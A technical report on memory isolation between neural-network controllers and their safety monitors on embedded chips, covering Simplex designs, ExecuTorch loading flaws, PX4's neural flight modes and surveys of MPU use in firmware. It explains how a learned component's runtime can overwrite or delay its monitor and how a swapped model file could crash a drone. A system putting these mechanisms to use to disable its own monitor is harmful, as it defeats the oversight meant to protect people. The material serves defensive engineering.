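# Memory isolation between machine learning components and safety monitors on embedded processors

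## How a learned component can disable its own safety monitor

Memory isolation keeps one piece of software on a chip from reading or changing the memory of another. It matters for machine learning because embedded devices, the small computers inside drones, cars and medical pumps, increasingly run a neural network on the same processor as the safety monitor meant to catch its mistakes. The monitor is a simple program that watches the system and overrides the learned component (the trained model and the software that runs it) when a safety condition is about to fail. When both use the same memory, a programming error in the learned component can alter the monitor or switch it off. Engineers guard against this with protection hardware in the processor, with small operating system kernels or hypervisors that manage that hardware, or by giving the monitor its own chip.

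### A network, a monitor and a fallback on one processor

The common arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers while the machine kept running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple controller for dangerous situations, and a safety monitor that selects which one runs the machine. In the systems this report covers, the high-performance controller is a learned component and the simple one is the fallback controller.

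The fallback controller needs only a simple, verified way of keeping or regaining safety, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), so it does not have to do the network's job. In Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the fallback is a preset roll and pull-up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). A second copy of the network would be a poor substitute because both copies would share the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this weakness of plain redundancy as the reason for pairing unlike controllers.

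In *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) put all three parts on one off-the-shelf processor and tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a three-degree-of-freedom helicopter. The main controller can be a neural network. Suppose it is, and the chip is steering the helicopter.

The chip runs in short control cycles. In each cycle, the learned component computes a motor command. The safety monitor predicts whether the helicopter would stay safe under that command, then writes its verdict, the command and the current cycle number to a fixed memory address. Near the end of the cycle, the fallback controller computes another command. A small program called the flushing task then reads all of this. If the cycle number is current, it sends the motors the learned component's command if the monitor judged it safe, or the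 fallback command otherwise, and resets a watchdog timer. This timer is a hardware countdown that restarts the whole chip from read-only storage if it isn't reset in time.

The helicopter's safety relies, many times a second, on a few bytes at a known memory address. Whether the learned component can access those bytes depends on the chip.

### Address spaces, privilege and protection hardware

An address space is the set of memory addresses that a program can use. The simplest chips have a single shared address space, in which any code can access any other code's data. The network's intermediate results might begin at address 100 and the monitor's tilt limit might sit at address 120, and only careful programming keeps the network from overwriting the limit. Some addresses refer to hardware controls rather than memory, so writing to one may change a motor's speed or the chip's own settings.

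Privileged mode is the processor state in which code may change protection settings and access all memory. An operating system kernel runs in this mode and normally runs applications in an unprivileged one, where they can only request kernel services through fixed entry points. Developers don't have to use the unprivileged mode, however. If the firmware leaves every program privileged from power-on, any program can turn off whatever protection exists with a single write.

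A memory protection unit (MPU) is hardware that checks each access by the processor against a short list of address ranges and permissions. It does not change the addresses, so the learned component can still refer to address 120. But if the list does not permit it to write there, the processor blocks the write and jumps to an error handler.

A memory management unit (MMU) translates addresses in pages, typically of a few kilobytes each, so that each program can have its own address space. Address 120 then refers to different physical memory in the learned component than in the monitor, and the learned component may have no address that reaches the monitor's data. The translation tables take up memory, and lookup times vary. Small microcontrollers therefore tend to have a memory protection unit (MPU) or nothing, while chips that run Linux have an MMU.

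Both kinds of hardware rely on privileged code to write the list or the tables, and a mistake in that code can undo the protection. The code is therefore part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must be correct for the protection to hold.

### Three routes to a useless monitor

A learned component can defeat its monitor by overwriting the monitor's memory or the settings that protect it. Suppose the monitor on the helicopter's chip has just rejected a command, and a stray write changes the stored rejection to an acceptance without altering the cycle number. The flushing task confirms that the number is current, sends the rejected command to the motors and resets the watchdog. No alarm goes off because the cycle passed every check on the chip. A write over the fallback controller's parameters could do similar harm and stay hidden until the fallback had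 to act.

Jagtap and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. In their fault model, faults elsewhere can silence the monitor, the fallback controller and the flushing task, but "may not change their logic or alter their output". Memory isolation has to enforce this assumption, and they acknowledge that their design gives no protection if the assumption is false.

The learned component can also starve the monitor of processor time or memory bandwidth. Even with its memory intact, the monitor cannot prevent a crash if it runs too late. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that the safety guarantee holds only if the monitor and fallback controller execute in every control cycle. The helicopter's watchdog partly addresses this, because a late verdict carries an old cycle number and triggers a restart. But the motors hold their last command during the restart, so the helicopter must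 already be in a state from which it will stay safe until the software is running again. Jagtap and colleagues point out that no such state exists for some machines if the restart is slow enough.

In the remaining route, which needs no fault in memory or timing, the learned component sends a harmful output and the monitor accepts it. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways this can happen. A range check passes a value that is within range but wrong for the situation. Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned. Monitors are also hard to specify for inputs that resemble the training data but still make the network fail, because these inputs are unexpected. The paper also warns against feeding the monitor sensor data that the learned component has already cleaned up, which is tempting because the clean-up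 code performs similar checks. A mistake in that code then gives bad data to both the network and the monitor, through a channel the designers created on purpose.

Spatial isolation prevents one component from reading or writing another's memory except as permitted, so it addresses only the overwriting. Limiting delay requires timing isolation, a known bound on how long one component can hold up another, and catching the harmful output that passes inspection requires a better monitor. Fenn and colleagues make a similar division when discussing certification. For a monitor at the highest aviation assurance level, the developer must show that no failure of the learned component can cause the monitor to fail, and that every failure of the learned component is detectable in all operating conditions. They think partitioning or isolation could in principle achieve the first, but they are doubtful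 about the second.

Putting the monitor on a second chip could avoid much of this trouble. Simplex designs that share a processor and an operating system protect only against bad logic in the main controller. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues noted in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (2009) that even formally verified fault tolerance at the application level remains exposed to errors in the operating system, the middleware and the microprocessor. Their remedy, described in *S3A* (2012), is to move the monitor and the fallback controller to a separate programmable logic chip. Using another core on the same chip gives weaker protection. Jagtap and colleagues note that a fault in a core at the highest privilege level may upset the power and clock settings of the entire platform, and conclude that full independence requires two boards. The added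 cost tends to rule out a second board in cheap devices.

### Why a neural network's software writes outside its memory

It is not obvious that a neural network should be able to overwrite anything. The model is a collection of numbers. Running it means multiplying and adding them, and the results are more numbers. A badly trained network produces bad numbers, but it puts them in the right place. (A few operations, such as looking up a row in a table, do use computed values as positions, and there the code has to check them.)

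The danger comes from the inference runtime, the library that loads a model and computes its outputs. Its parser reads the model file, which contains the weights and the sizes and positions of blocks of data. Its memory planner allocates space for inputs, outputs and intermediate values in a block of memory called the tensor arena. Each operation, such as matrix multiplication, has an arithmetic routine that loops over that memory. Drivers pass work to accelerators and may need privileged access. All of this software is often written in C or C++, which don't automatically stop a program from writing past the end of a buffer.

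ExecuTorch, PyTorch's runtime for phones and embedded devices, provides well-documented examples. Several flaws in its model-loading code became public in July and August 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-54949 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a heap buffer overflow, which is a write past the end of a block of memory allocated while the program runs. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54951* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a group of related overflows with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2025-54952 Detail* (2025) describes an integer overflow during loading that could make the runtime reserve less memory than it needed, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-30404* (2025) describes a similar one that caused allocations to overlap. Any of these flaws could let an attacker run code on the device. Later versions of ExecuTorch correct them.

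Made-up numbers make the step from arithmetic to overwriting easier to follow. Suppose the runtime keeps sizes in eight bits. The largest size it can represent is 255, and 256 wraps round to 0. A model file describes a tensor (an array of numbers) with 65 values of 4 bytes each:

- True size: 65 × 4 = 260 bytes.
- Size after wrapping: 260 − 256 = 4 bytes.
- Memory reserved: addresses 100 to 103.

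The runtime compares 4 bytes with the free space, and the check passes. The arithmetic routine counts values, not bytes, so it still writes all 65 values. The first goes to address 100, the second to 104, and the sixth to 120, where the monitor stores its tilt limit. A limit of 30 degrees might now be 4,000. The monitor still runs on schedule, but it compares each tilt with 4,000 and never switches to the fallback controller.

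Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren (2026) demonstrated the same mechanism at full scale in *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment*, an audit for the security firm Trail of Bits. They built a model file containing a tensor of 2²¹ × 2²¹ × 2²⁰ = 2⁶² values. At 4 bytes each, the values take up 2⁶⁴ bytes, one more than the largest number that fits in 64 bits, so the computed size was 0 and the bounds check passed. The tensor's buffer had room for only 12 values, and the routine kept writing into neighbouring memory until it reached an unmapped address and the program crashed. On a 32-bit processor, the usual kind in microcontrollers, 2³⁰ values of 4 bytes are enough for the size to wrap to 0.

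That crash happened because the MMU on an ordinary computer leaves gaps between the regions a program may use, and the runaway loop ran into one. By then the loop had already overwritten other data belonging to the same program. If the monitor is part of that program, or if the chip has no memory protection and everything is in effect one program, the monitor's data can be among the first things the loop overwrites.

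A model file doesn't have to be malicious to disable a safety monitor. In the matrix multiplication routine for Cadence HiFi signal processors, a developer evidently meant to fill a buffer with zeros but instead wrote a single zero to the four bytes just past its end. Any model that uses the routine triggers this flaw. Cygan and colleagues rated it low. In their scenario, the buffer kept its old contents, so the network produced wrong results. That rating fits a device where those four bytes are unimportant, but if they hold a flag that enables the safety monitor, the zero turns the monitor off.

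The audit also found causes of delay. One loop was supposed to stop when its counter fell below zero, but the counter's type could not hold negative numbers. A model file could also contain a jump instruction that pointed to itself, and the runtime did not limit how many instructions it would execute. An MPU does not prevent this second problem, because such a loop can stay entirely within its own memory.

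Repairing the runtime is unlikely to make isolation unnecessary. The audit reported 42 findings, 8 of them of high severity, and the ExecuTorch team had fixed 37 by the review of late April 2026. But the three auditors had spent only nine engineer-weeks and had not covered all the code, and they were convinced that more high-severity flaws remained. They did not examine in depth the software for Arm's Ethos-U, an accelerator for microcontrollers. They also suggested writing the next generation of the library in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which would stop the program before an out-of-bounds write corrupted anything. That would prevent much of the overwriting, at least if the arithmetic routines and the vendors' drivers were rewritten as well. A monitor running in the same program would still have to survive the stop.

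### Accidents, attackers and what the isolation protects

The memory layout determines what an accidental write overwrites. The write may hit unused bytes for years, until a developer adds a variable that shifts the layout by four bytes, and the same write may then corrupt data in use. Accidental writes are also untargeted, so a faulty multiplication routine would hit the register that disables the MPU only by chance.

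An attacker who controls the runtime will look for a way to disable the monitor. Flaws in model loading can help by turning an imprecise overwrite into a precise one. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-23561* (2022) describes such a flaw in TensorFlow Lite, Google's runtime for phones and small devices. A crafted model could overwrite the list that the memory allocator uses for bookkeeping, and under certain conditions the attacker could then write to arbitrary addresses. An attacker who can do this, or who has code running inside the learned component, can try every kernel service repeatedly until one works. Tests that inject random faults provide little evidence of how well a system would resist such an attacker.

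How easily an attacker gets in depends on where the model comes from. Cygan and colleagues noted that microcontroller firmware commonly has the model built in or fetches it from trusted storage, and for that reason they raised their estimate of how difficult one of the loading flaws would be to exploit. The attacker would first have to compromise the build or update process. A device that accepts models from elsewhere lacks this barrier, and Cygan and colleagues advised against loading models from untrusted sources with ExecuTorch until its checks had improved significantly. Inputs can also give an attacker a way in. The researchers found that an oversized input could overrun a small variable in the code that prepares data for the network.

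Each isolation mechanism in the following cases should be judged by which route it closes, whether it protects against attackers as well as accidents, and which property of the monitor it preserves. Integrity means that nothing unauthorised changes the monitor's code, data or settings. Availability means that the monitor runs in time. Confidentiality means that the learned component cannot read anything it is not authorised to read.

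A safety monitor depends mainly on integrity and availability, because a stray read does not change its verdict. Such a read can still be serious. In one of the audit's examples, a sound file with a false length in its header made the runtime copy up to a megabyte of neighbouring memory, which might include cryptographic keys. An ordinary design may also give up the confidentiality of some data while preserving its integrity. For example, an engineer may let the learned component read the monitor's current limits, so that the network can avoid needless switches to the fallback, but not write them.

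## PX4: a neural flight controller in one shared address space

PX4 is open-source autopilot software for drones. It runs on a small flight control board, reads the sensors, estimates the drone's position and orientation, and drives the motors. Since version 1.17, developers have been able to let a neural network on the same board control the motors. The network's software shares one address space with the conventional controllers that take over when the pilot switches the network off, and no memory protection keeps a fault in one from reaching the other.

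### What the network replaces

A conventional drone controller works in stages. In PX4, the position controller turns the distance to the target into a desired velocity, and further controllers turn that into a tilt, then rotation rates, then torques. The last stage, control allocation, divides the work among the motors. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) replaced all of these stages with one network that maps the drone's state directly to motor commands.

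The network takes 15 numbers as input. According to PX4's *Neural Networks*, three are for the distance to the target, six for the drone's orientation, three for its velocity and three for its rotation rates. The network has two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons, and four outputs, one per motor. The layers are fully connected, so there are (15 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 4 + 4) = 3,236 weights and biases. At 4 bytes each, they take up about 13 kilobytes. Hegre and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator and run it with TensorFlow Lite Micro, an inference runtime for microcontrollers.

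The network appears to pilots as an extra flight mode called Neural Control. According to PX4's *Neural Network Module*, the neural module sends one message at boot to register the mode and another to turn control allocation off whenever the mode is active. Once the pilot selects the mode, the module publishes motor commands directly. The conventional controllers stay in the firmware, so the pilot can switch back to them.

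In a Simplex architecture, these conventional controllers would be the fallback. The pilot does much of the safety monitor's job by watching the drone and flipping a switch. PX4 also has automatic failsafes, including one added in version 1.18 that terminates the flight, and can release a parachute, if the drone sinks too far below its setpoint during altitude-controlled flight.

### The flight test and the processor time

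Hegre and colleagues flew a 1.2-kilogram quadcopter in a room with a motion capture system. Its flight control board had an STM32H743, a microcontroller with a 460 MHz Arm Cortex-M7 core, 1 megabyte of working memory and 2 megabytes of flash. The drone also carried a much faster NVIDIA computer, but only to relay position measurements from the motion capture system.

The drone took off in PX4's ordinary position mode, switched to the network in mid-air, flew a square, and switched back to position mode to land. The network followed the path about as well as it had in simulation. The motor commands differed more from simulation, which Hegre and colleagues attribute to poor estimates of how quickly the motors respond. The flight demonstrated the switch back to the conventional controllers with healthy software, but not after a fault, because nobody corrupted any memory or made the network fail.

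The module runs each time a new measurement of the drone's rotation arrives, 650 times a second, so a new cycle starts about every 1,538 microseconds. Inference takes about 93.4 microseconds, and the whole loop, including preparing inputs and scaling outputs, takes 137.6 microseconds.

- Share of processor time for inference: 93.4 ÷ 1,538 ≈ 6.1%.
- Share for the whole loop: 137.6 ÷ 1,538 ≈ 8.9%.

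That leaves about 91% of the processor for everything else. But each measurement is a single figure, and guaranteeing that the network never delays the other software would require a worst-case figure.

### An experimental mode, and a second one

PX4 described the neural control mode in its version 1.17 announcement as a path for research and bench testing, not a replacement for the production controller. Version 1.18 is the stable release as of December 2026, according to PX4's release notes, and PX4's *Neural Network Control* still labels the mode experimental. Developers have to build special firmware to use it. The module needs about 50 kilobytes of flash storage, and many boards have so little left that developers must remove something else, such as support for fixed-wing aircraft.

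Version 1.18 also added a second experimental neural mode, RAPTOR. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (*RAPTOR*, 2025) trained 1,000 networks, each for a different simulated quadcopter, and then trained a single network of 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. This network uses a memory of recent motion to infer how the drone it is flying responds. Eschmann and colleagues tested it on 10 real quadcopters weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. In *VLN on the Fly* (2026), other researchers used RAPTOR without retraining on the flight controller of a drone that navigates from camera images and natural-language instructions.

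### One program, many stacks

On flight control boards, PX4 runs on NuttX, a small real-time operating system. NuttX normally uses a flat build, in which the kernel and all applications form a single program. Every component can access every other, as described in NuttX's documentation. On a Cortex-M chip, this program uses physical addresses directly, according to NuttX's *Memory Configurations*.

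PX4 consists of modules, such as the position controller, the GPS driver and the neural module. PX4's architecture overview describes two ways to run them. A module can run as a task with its own stack, the memory that holds its local variables and the addresses its functions return to. Or it can join a work queue, where several modules take turns on one stack and cannot interrupt each other. The neural module starts whenever a particular message arrives, as work-queue modules can, so it probably shares a stack with other modules.

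Each task has its own stack, but any module can write to any stack. Modules also exchange data through uORB, PX4's message system, which keeps its messages in shared memory.

### Following a stray write out of the tensor arena

The following example is reasoning from this architecture, not a reported incident, and its error and addresses are invented. The network's first hidden layer produces 64 values of 4 bytes each, or 256 bytes. Suppose a mistake in the inference runtime reserves only half of that space, at the very end of the tensor arena:

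- Memory reserved: addresses 5000 to 5127, enough for 32 values.
- Memory written: addresses 5000 to 5255, all 64 values.
- Memory overwritten outside the arena: addresses 5128 to 5255.

On a microcontroller, the arena can be a fixed buffer in the application, according to NuttX's *tflite-micro TensorFlow Lite Micro*. The linker, which assigns addresses when a developer builds the firmware, determines what follows the buffer in memory.

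The overwritten memory might hold the fallback controller's state. Suppose address 5160 holds the overall gain of the conventional roll-rate controller, which sets how strongly the controller corrects unwanted rolling. The layer writes its 41st value to that address. Because the layer replaces negative results with zero, that value may well be 0, and with a gain of 0 the controller does not correct rolling at all. The fault goes unnoticed while the network is flying the drone, because the network does not use this gain. When the network later starts to drift and the pilot switches back to the conventional controllers, the drone rolls over.

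If a message buffer follows the arena instead, the effect depends largely on how soon a module reads the buffer and how often PX4 renews the message. A new rotation measurement replaces the old one within about 1.5 milliseconds, although the faulty routine may then overwrite it again. A message that PX4 rarely sends can stay wrong for longer. For instance, the neural module reads the current flight mode from a status message. If stray values changed the mode number in that message, the module could stop sending motor commands while the drone still depended on it.

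PX4 rejects some impossible values. Since version 1.18, control allocation stops the motors if the thrust command is not a number, and the conventional attitude controller ignores unusable setpoints. Previously, a single unusable setpoint disabled attitude control until the next reboot, according to the release notes. But these checks accept a wrong value if it is an ordinary number. The thrust check also doesn't cover the network's commands, because the neural mode turns off control allocation.

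The stray values could also overwrite a function's return address on another task's stack. The processor would then jump to a meaningless address and probably crash. A crash is easier to notice than a changed gain, but it stops everything on the board, including the fallback controller.

### What the stack check and a watchdog would catch

PX4 periodically checks that every stack has enough free space. It uses stack colouring, in which the system fills a new stack with a known pattern and later measures how much of the pattern remains. If little is left, the task has nearly used up its stack.

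This check helps find stacks that are too small. It would miss the changed gain and the changed message, because neither is in a stack. It would also miss a changed return address, which lies in the part of the stack already in use. Stray values in the unused part might trigger a warning, but only after the damage, and the warning would point to the stack's owner instead of the neural module.

A watchdog timer would catch many crashes and freezes and restart the board, but it might miss an endless loop in the neural module. The loop would block the other modules on the same work queue, but a higher-priority task elsewhere could keep resetting the timer. Engineers can avoid this by resetting the watchdog only after every important module has signaled that it is running. Even then, the watchdog would not detect the zero gain, since all modules would still run on time. A restart in mid-air is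 safe only if the drone, like Jagtap and colleagues' helicopter, can do without its software until the restart finishes.

PX4 also checks whether flight modes like the neural one are responsive. It sends the module a request and marks the mode as unresponsive if no reply comes, but a module with corrupted memory can still reply.

Stray writes could also come from PX4's conventional code, in which version 1.18 fixed several memory errors. With some magnetometers, a temperature correction overran a stack buffer once a second. Unplugging the USB cable at the wrong moment could crash the flight controller or corrupt its heap, the memory that programs allocate while running. PX4 also lists out-of-bounds reads and writes in the code that handles input from external devices and links, including GPS receivers. In a flat build, the fallback controller is exposed to errors in all of this code, so it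 would not be safe even if the network were removed.

### Where the network's numbers come from

For the original neural module, a developer converts the trained network into an array of numbers and compiles it into the firmware, as PX4's *TensorFlow Lite Micro (TFLM)* explains. This lowers the risk considerably because no outsider supplies a model file, so an attacker would have little use for model-loading flaws like those in ExecuTorch.

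The network's layers also stay the same size throughout a flight, so an overflow like the one in the example would happen on every run, and developers would have a good chance of finding it before take-off. Since version 1.18, they can run PX4 in simulation with AddressSanitizer, which detects many out-of-bounds accesses. These simulated runs would miss errors that occur only on the real board, such as those in hardware drivers.

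RAPTOR lacks the protection of a compiled-in model because it reads its network from a file on the SD card. PX4's *RAPTOR* presents this as a convenience, since developers can upload a new network without replacing the firmware. They upload it over MAVLink, the protocol that connects drones to ground stations. PX4 tightened the checks on MAVLink file transfers in version 1.17. It also supports message signing, which lets a drone reject messages from untrusted senders, but signing is active only if the SD card holds a valid key. When signing is inactive, someone with access to the radio link could probably replace the network with one trained to crash the drone, without exploiting a memory error.

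The same documentation calls the RAPTOR module "completely decoupled from all other PX4 logic". That fairly describes how the code is organised, but it does not apply to memory in a flat build.

### The protected build and its single region for applications

NuttX also offers a protected build, which uses the chip's memory protection unit (MPU) and consists of two programs. One contains the kernel and runs in privileged mode. The other contains all the applications, runs in unprivileged mode and reaches the kernel only through system calls, so an application cannot overwrite the kernel's memory or directly switch off the MPU.

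By default, the kernel and the applications share one heap, which leaves the kernel's allocations exposed. To protect them, the developer has to enable a separate kernel heap.

Separating the two programs with the MPU takes extra memory and time. The MPU on many Cortex-M chips has only eight regions. Each region's size must be a power of two, and its starting address must be a multiple of that size, so some memory goes unused. The firmware also grows because both programs need their own copy of some code, such as the C library. NuttX's developers give no measurements of this growth. System calls take longer than ordinary function calls, though the developers expect the difference to be negligible in typical applications.

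The protected build would change very little for the drone in the example. If the network and the roll-rate controller are both applications, they belong to the same unprivileged program and share its flat address space, so the layer's 41st value would still overwrite the gain at address 5160.

A developer could get some separation by moving the safety monitor and the fallback controller to the kernel side. The processor would then block the stray write. But the monitor and the fallback would run in privileged mode, where their own bugs could damage the kernel, and the aircraft would still need a way to keep flying after the blocked write.

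Such a design would also leave PX4's messages open to misuse. One of them is a flight mode's request to postpone failsafes. The neural module does not send this request, but an attacker in control of the module might. The MPU only checks addresses, so the kernel would have to check which messages each module may send.

### Porting trouble: code that disables interrupts

Moving PX4 to the protected build has caused problems. In *Atomic sections via masking global interrupts*, a discussion on PX4's developer forum, a developer described porting PX4 to a RISC-V chip. A protected build already existed for fmu-v5, an Arm-based board design. PX4 disables interrupts during some short operations so that nothing else can run until they finish. Only privileged code may disable interrupts, and much of PX4 runs without privileges in the protected build.

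On RISC-V, the attempt to disable interrupts crashed the whole system. Arm processors silently ignore the instruction, and the program continues as if interrupts were off. The developer warned that the resulting errors would be nearly impossible to track down.

Such an error could arise in a timestamp, because a 32-bit processor may store a 64-bit time in two halves. When a clock that counts microseconds reaches 2³², after about 72 minutes, the upper half has to change from 0 to 1 and the lower half from its maximum to 0. If an interrupt arrives between the two changes, its code may read the new upper half with the old lower half, which gives a time of about 143 minutes. A controller that used this value to calculate elapsed time would be wrong by more than an hour. The error might appear once in hundreds of flights, and the MPU would not detect it because every access was permitted.

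Another participant replied that only drivers that set 64-bit timestamps while handling an interrupt needed this method. The fix therefore kept it for the kernel and for flat builds, and let the compiler add ordinary locks in applications. The developer had also written a more general solution, but dropped it because it used almost 6 kilobytes of flash storage. The fix depends on the build system correctly marking each module as kernel or application code. On Arm, mistakenly marking an application as kernel code would bring back the silent failure.

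### The kernel build

NuttX's kernel build would separate the network from the fallback controller by giving each application a private address space. But it requires a memory management unit (MMU), which the STM32H743 does not have.

PX4 would also need changes to run each module in its own address space. PX4's overview describes this as possible "with minimal effort" and names the message system and the parameter interface among the parts that developers would have to change. The interrupt problem suggests that this estimate may be optimistic. Moving to a larger chip with an MMU would not be enough by itself, because on Linux PX4 runs its modules as threads of a single process, which share one address space.

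## Isolation in deployed firmware: a survey of 1,797 images and the Toyota throttle case

Much of the firmware on small chips is as unprotected as PX4's flat build. *Where's the "up"?!* (Tan, Ma and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,797 firmware images for Arm's Cortex-M processors, the family that includes the chip on PX4's flight control board. Only 10 images ran any code unprivileged, and only 24 used a memory protection unit (MPU). Most of the images came from small consumer devices. Car software rarely becomes public, but a dispute over Toyota's electronic throttle led outside experts to examine its software and argue in court about its fail-safes.

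### How Tan and colleagues collected and analysed the images

A firmware image is the file that a manufacturer loads onto a chip. Manufacturers seldom publish these files for small devices. Tan and colleagues gathered 1,687 candidate files from the websites of 25 chip and device vendors, but none was Cortex-M firmware. Phone apps were a better source because many gadgets receive their updates through an app that contains the new firmware, and the researchers extracted the files from such apps. They also used earlier research collections, including 790 images from one called FirmXRay.

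The images contain machine code without the programmers' names for functions and variables. The researchers worked out where in memory each image belongs, used the reverse-engineering program Ghidra to convert it to readable instructions, and searched for telltale patterns. To find unprivileged code, they looked at changes to the processor register that controls the privilege level.

### Ten images with unprivileged code

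All 10 images with unprivileged code are for chips from Nordic Semiconductor. Of the 24 images that use an MPU, 5 use Arm's standard unit and 19 use a simplified version by Nordic. The simplified version controls only reading and writing, and it supports two protection domains, which is too few to isolate a learned component, a safety monitor and a kernel from one another.

An MPU does little against an attacker whose code is privileged. Only 10 of the 1,797 images have unprivileged code, and 8 of those belong to the FirmXRay collection, where no image uses Arm's standard MPU. At most 2 images can therefore combine that MPU with unprivileged code, as NuttX's protected build does.

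Having an operating system made little difference. Tan and colleagues found FreeRTOS, a popular operating system for microcontrollers, in 66 images and Arm's Mbed OS in another 13. At least 69 of these 79 images run everything in privileged mode and use the operating system as a library.

The sample is seriously limited because 1,458 of the images, or 81%, are for Nordic's chips. STMicroelectronics, which makes the chip on PX4's board, accounts for 4, and NXP for 1. Collecting firmware from phone apps also favours gadgets that pair with a phone. Cars and aircraft have to meet safety standards that most gadgets do not, so their firmware may well use more protection, but this sample is weak evidence either way.

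### Other counts of MPU use

Nino, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling IoT Security in Reality*, assembled a more varied collection. They also extracted firmware from apps, and reconstructed the web addresses from which apps download updates. They obtained 3,692 distinct images for chips from at least 11 vendors, and identified 891 of them as Nordic's. They then searched the 2,631 Arm images they could analyse for instructions that access the registers of an MPU, including Nordic's simplified MPU.

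*FIRMLINE* (Balgavy and Muench, 2024) started from 21,755 files, most of which came from Android phones, where they run internal components. Its automated process could analyse 756 Arm images for MPU use.

| Survey | Arm images analysed | Main origin | Images with signs of MPU use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 1,797 | Devices with Nordic chips | 24 (1.3%) |
| Nino and colleagues | 2,631 | Consumer devices with phone apps | 41 (1.6%) |
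| Balgavy and Muench | 756 | Research collections and phone components | 42 (5.6%) |

The first two percentages are close, although Nino and colleagues relied much less on Nordic. The third is higher mainly because 25 of the 42 images come from phones and 13 from a collection of samples used in earlier research. Balgavy and Muench also included the FirmXRay images and, like Tan and colleagues, found that none of them used Arm's standard MPU. This agreement is a useful check on the method, but the overlap means the surveys are not independent.

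The percentages may overstate how common isolation is. Nino and colleagues did not check whether the instructions that access the MPU could ever run. Firmware may also use the MPU only to stop the processor from executing data as code, which does not protect a monitor's variables from the neural network. Errors in converting machine code, however, can hide real MPU use, which would make the percentages too low.

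Counting system calls is less reliable. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Work-in-Progress*, used instructions that request kernel services as evidence that an image separates kernel from applications, and reported this separation in 2.4% of 1,000 sampled images. But Tan and colleagues found 1,466 images that run everything in privileged mode and still use the Arm version of such an instruction, for example to call Nordic's radio software. The same problem affects Balgavy and Muench's finding that 415 of their 756 images probably had an operating system.

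More recent work adds little to the count. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025) gives 1.78% as the share of firmware with privilege separation, but that figure matches Tan and colleagues' result for a different feature, which stops debuggers from copying a chip's memory. Their result for privilege separation is 0.56%. Li, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SoK*, combined the collections of Nino and colleagues and of Balgavy and Muench into 4,571 distinct Cortex-M images, but used them to test tools that run firmware in an emulator. Between them, the tools could test only 1,580 images for crashes by feeding them random inputs, and these tests reached on average 10% of the code. It would therefore be difficult to use emulation to check whether the MPU code in thousands of images ever runs.

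### What operating systems offer and what developers switch on

The operating systems only partly explain the low numbers. Zhou, Jiang and Guan (2023), in *Understanding MPU Usage in Microcontroller-based Systems in the Wild*, surveyed 30 operating systems and listed results for the 23 that run on microcontrollers. Eleven of these support an MPU, which is mandatory in 3 and optional in 8. FreeRTOS and embOS each appear twice in the list because they have separate versions with and without MPU support. NuttX, which PX4 uses, is not on the list.

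Separating a learned component from a monitor requires a feature that keeps tasks out of each other's memory. Eight of the 23 operating systems offer this feature, and five of those eight either turn it on by default or make it compulsory. A developer who wants isolation may therefore have to choose an operating system that offers it.

In *Tabula Rasa* (2024), Potyondy, Rashid and colleagues studied whether developers turn on memory protection when they have the choice. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects built on three open-source operating systems. To exclude toy projects, they dropped those with fewer than 10 stars (users' bookmarks) or no changes in five years. They then searched the rest for the keywords that turn protection on.

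Process isolation, which keeps tasks away from the kernel and from each other, appeared in 20 of 249 FreeRTOS projects and 15 of 87 projects using Zephyr, another small operating system. That is about 10% of the combined projects, several times the share of firmware images that use an MPU at all. The two figures are hard to compare because popular open-source projects differ from commercial devices, and a keyword in the source code does not prove that a product ships with the feature enabled.

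### Why developers leave protection off

Zhou and colleagues blame default settings, the extra work, the MPU's small number of regions and the delay it adds. They measured about 3.5 microseconds per privilege switch in FreeRTOS on a 25 MHz Cortex-M4, which they consider too slow for many systems with strict deadlines. Potyondy and colleagues measured 224 extra cycles per task switch in Zephyr with protection on, and doubt that this would matter to most devices.

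The cost would probably be small for a neural controller like PX4's, which runs 650 times a second at 460 MHz. Suppose each run needs two task switches, and each switch costs the same 224 cycles:

- Extra cycles per second: 650 × 2 × 224 = 291,200.
- Share of processor time: 291,200 ÷ 460,000,000 ≈ 0.06%.

The overhead would differ on PX4's processor, and frequent kernel calls would increase it. But it would have to be more than a hundred times larger to match the 8.9% that the neural module already uses.

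Potyondy and colleagues think the effort required of developers is the bigger obstacle. In FreeRTOS, 121 projects used a software check for stack overflows, while only 20 used the hardware version. Both use processor time, but the software check needs one setting, whereas the hardware version requires developers to assign memory regions to each task. RIOT, the third operating system, has a hardware stack guard that they describe as on by default for boards with a suitable MPU, though Zhou and colleagues had listed it as off by default. All 10 RIOT projects left it on. This small sample suggests that developers accept protection when it takes no work.

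Some developers don't know that Cortex-M chips support privilege separation. In *We just did not have that on the embedded system*, 19 of 22 participants in an embedded security competition were unaware of it.

Adding isolation late can also mean redesigning the firmware. Intel publishes Zephyr-based firmware for the controller that manages power and cooling in PCs. Potyondy and colleagues found places where one of the firmware's tasks directly changes memory that another manages, so turning on process isolation would break the existing code. They also examined InfiniTime, smartwatch firmware whose tasks share data freely. In a simulator, a single line they added to the display task stopped the heart-rate controller.

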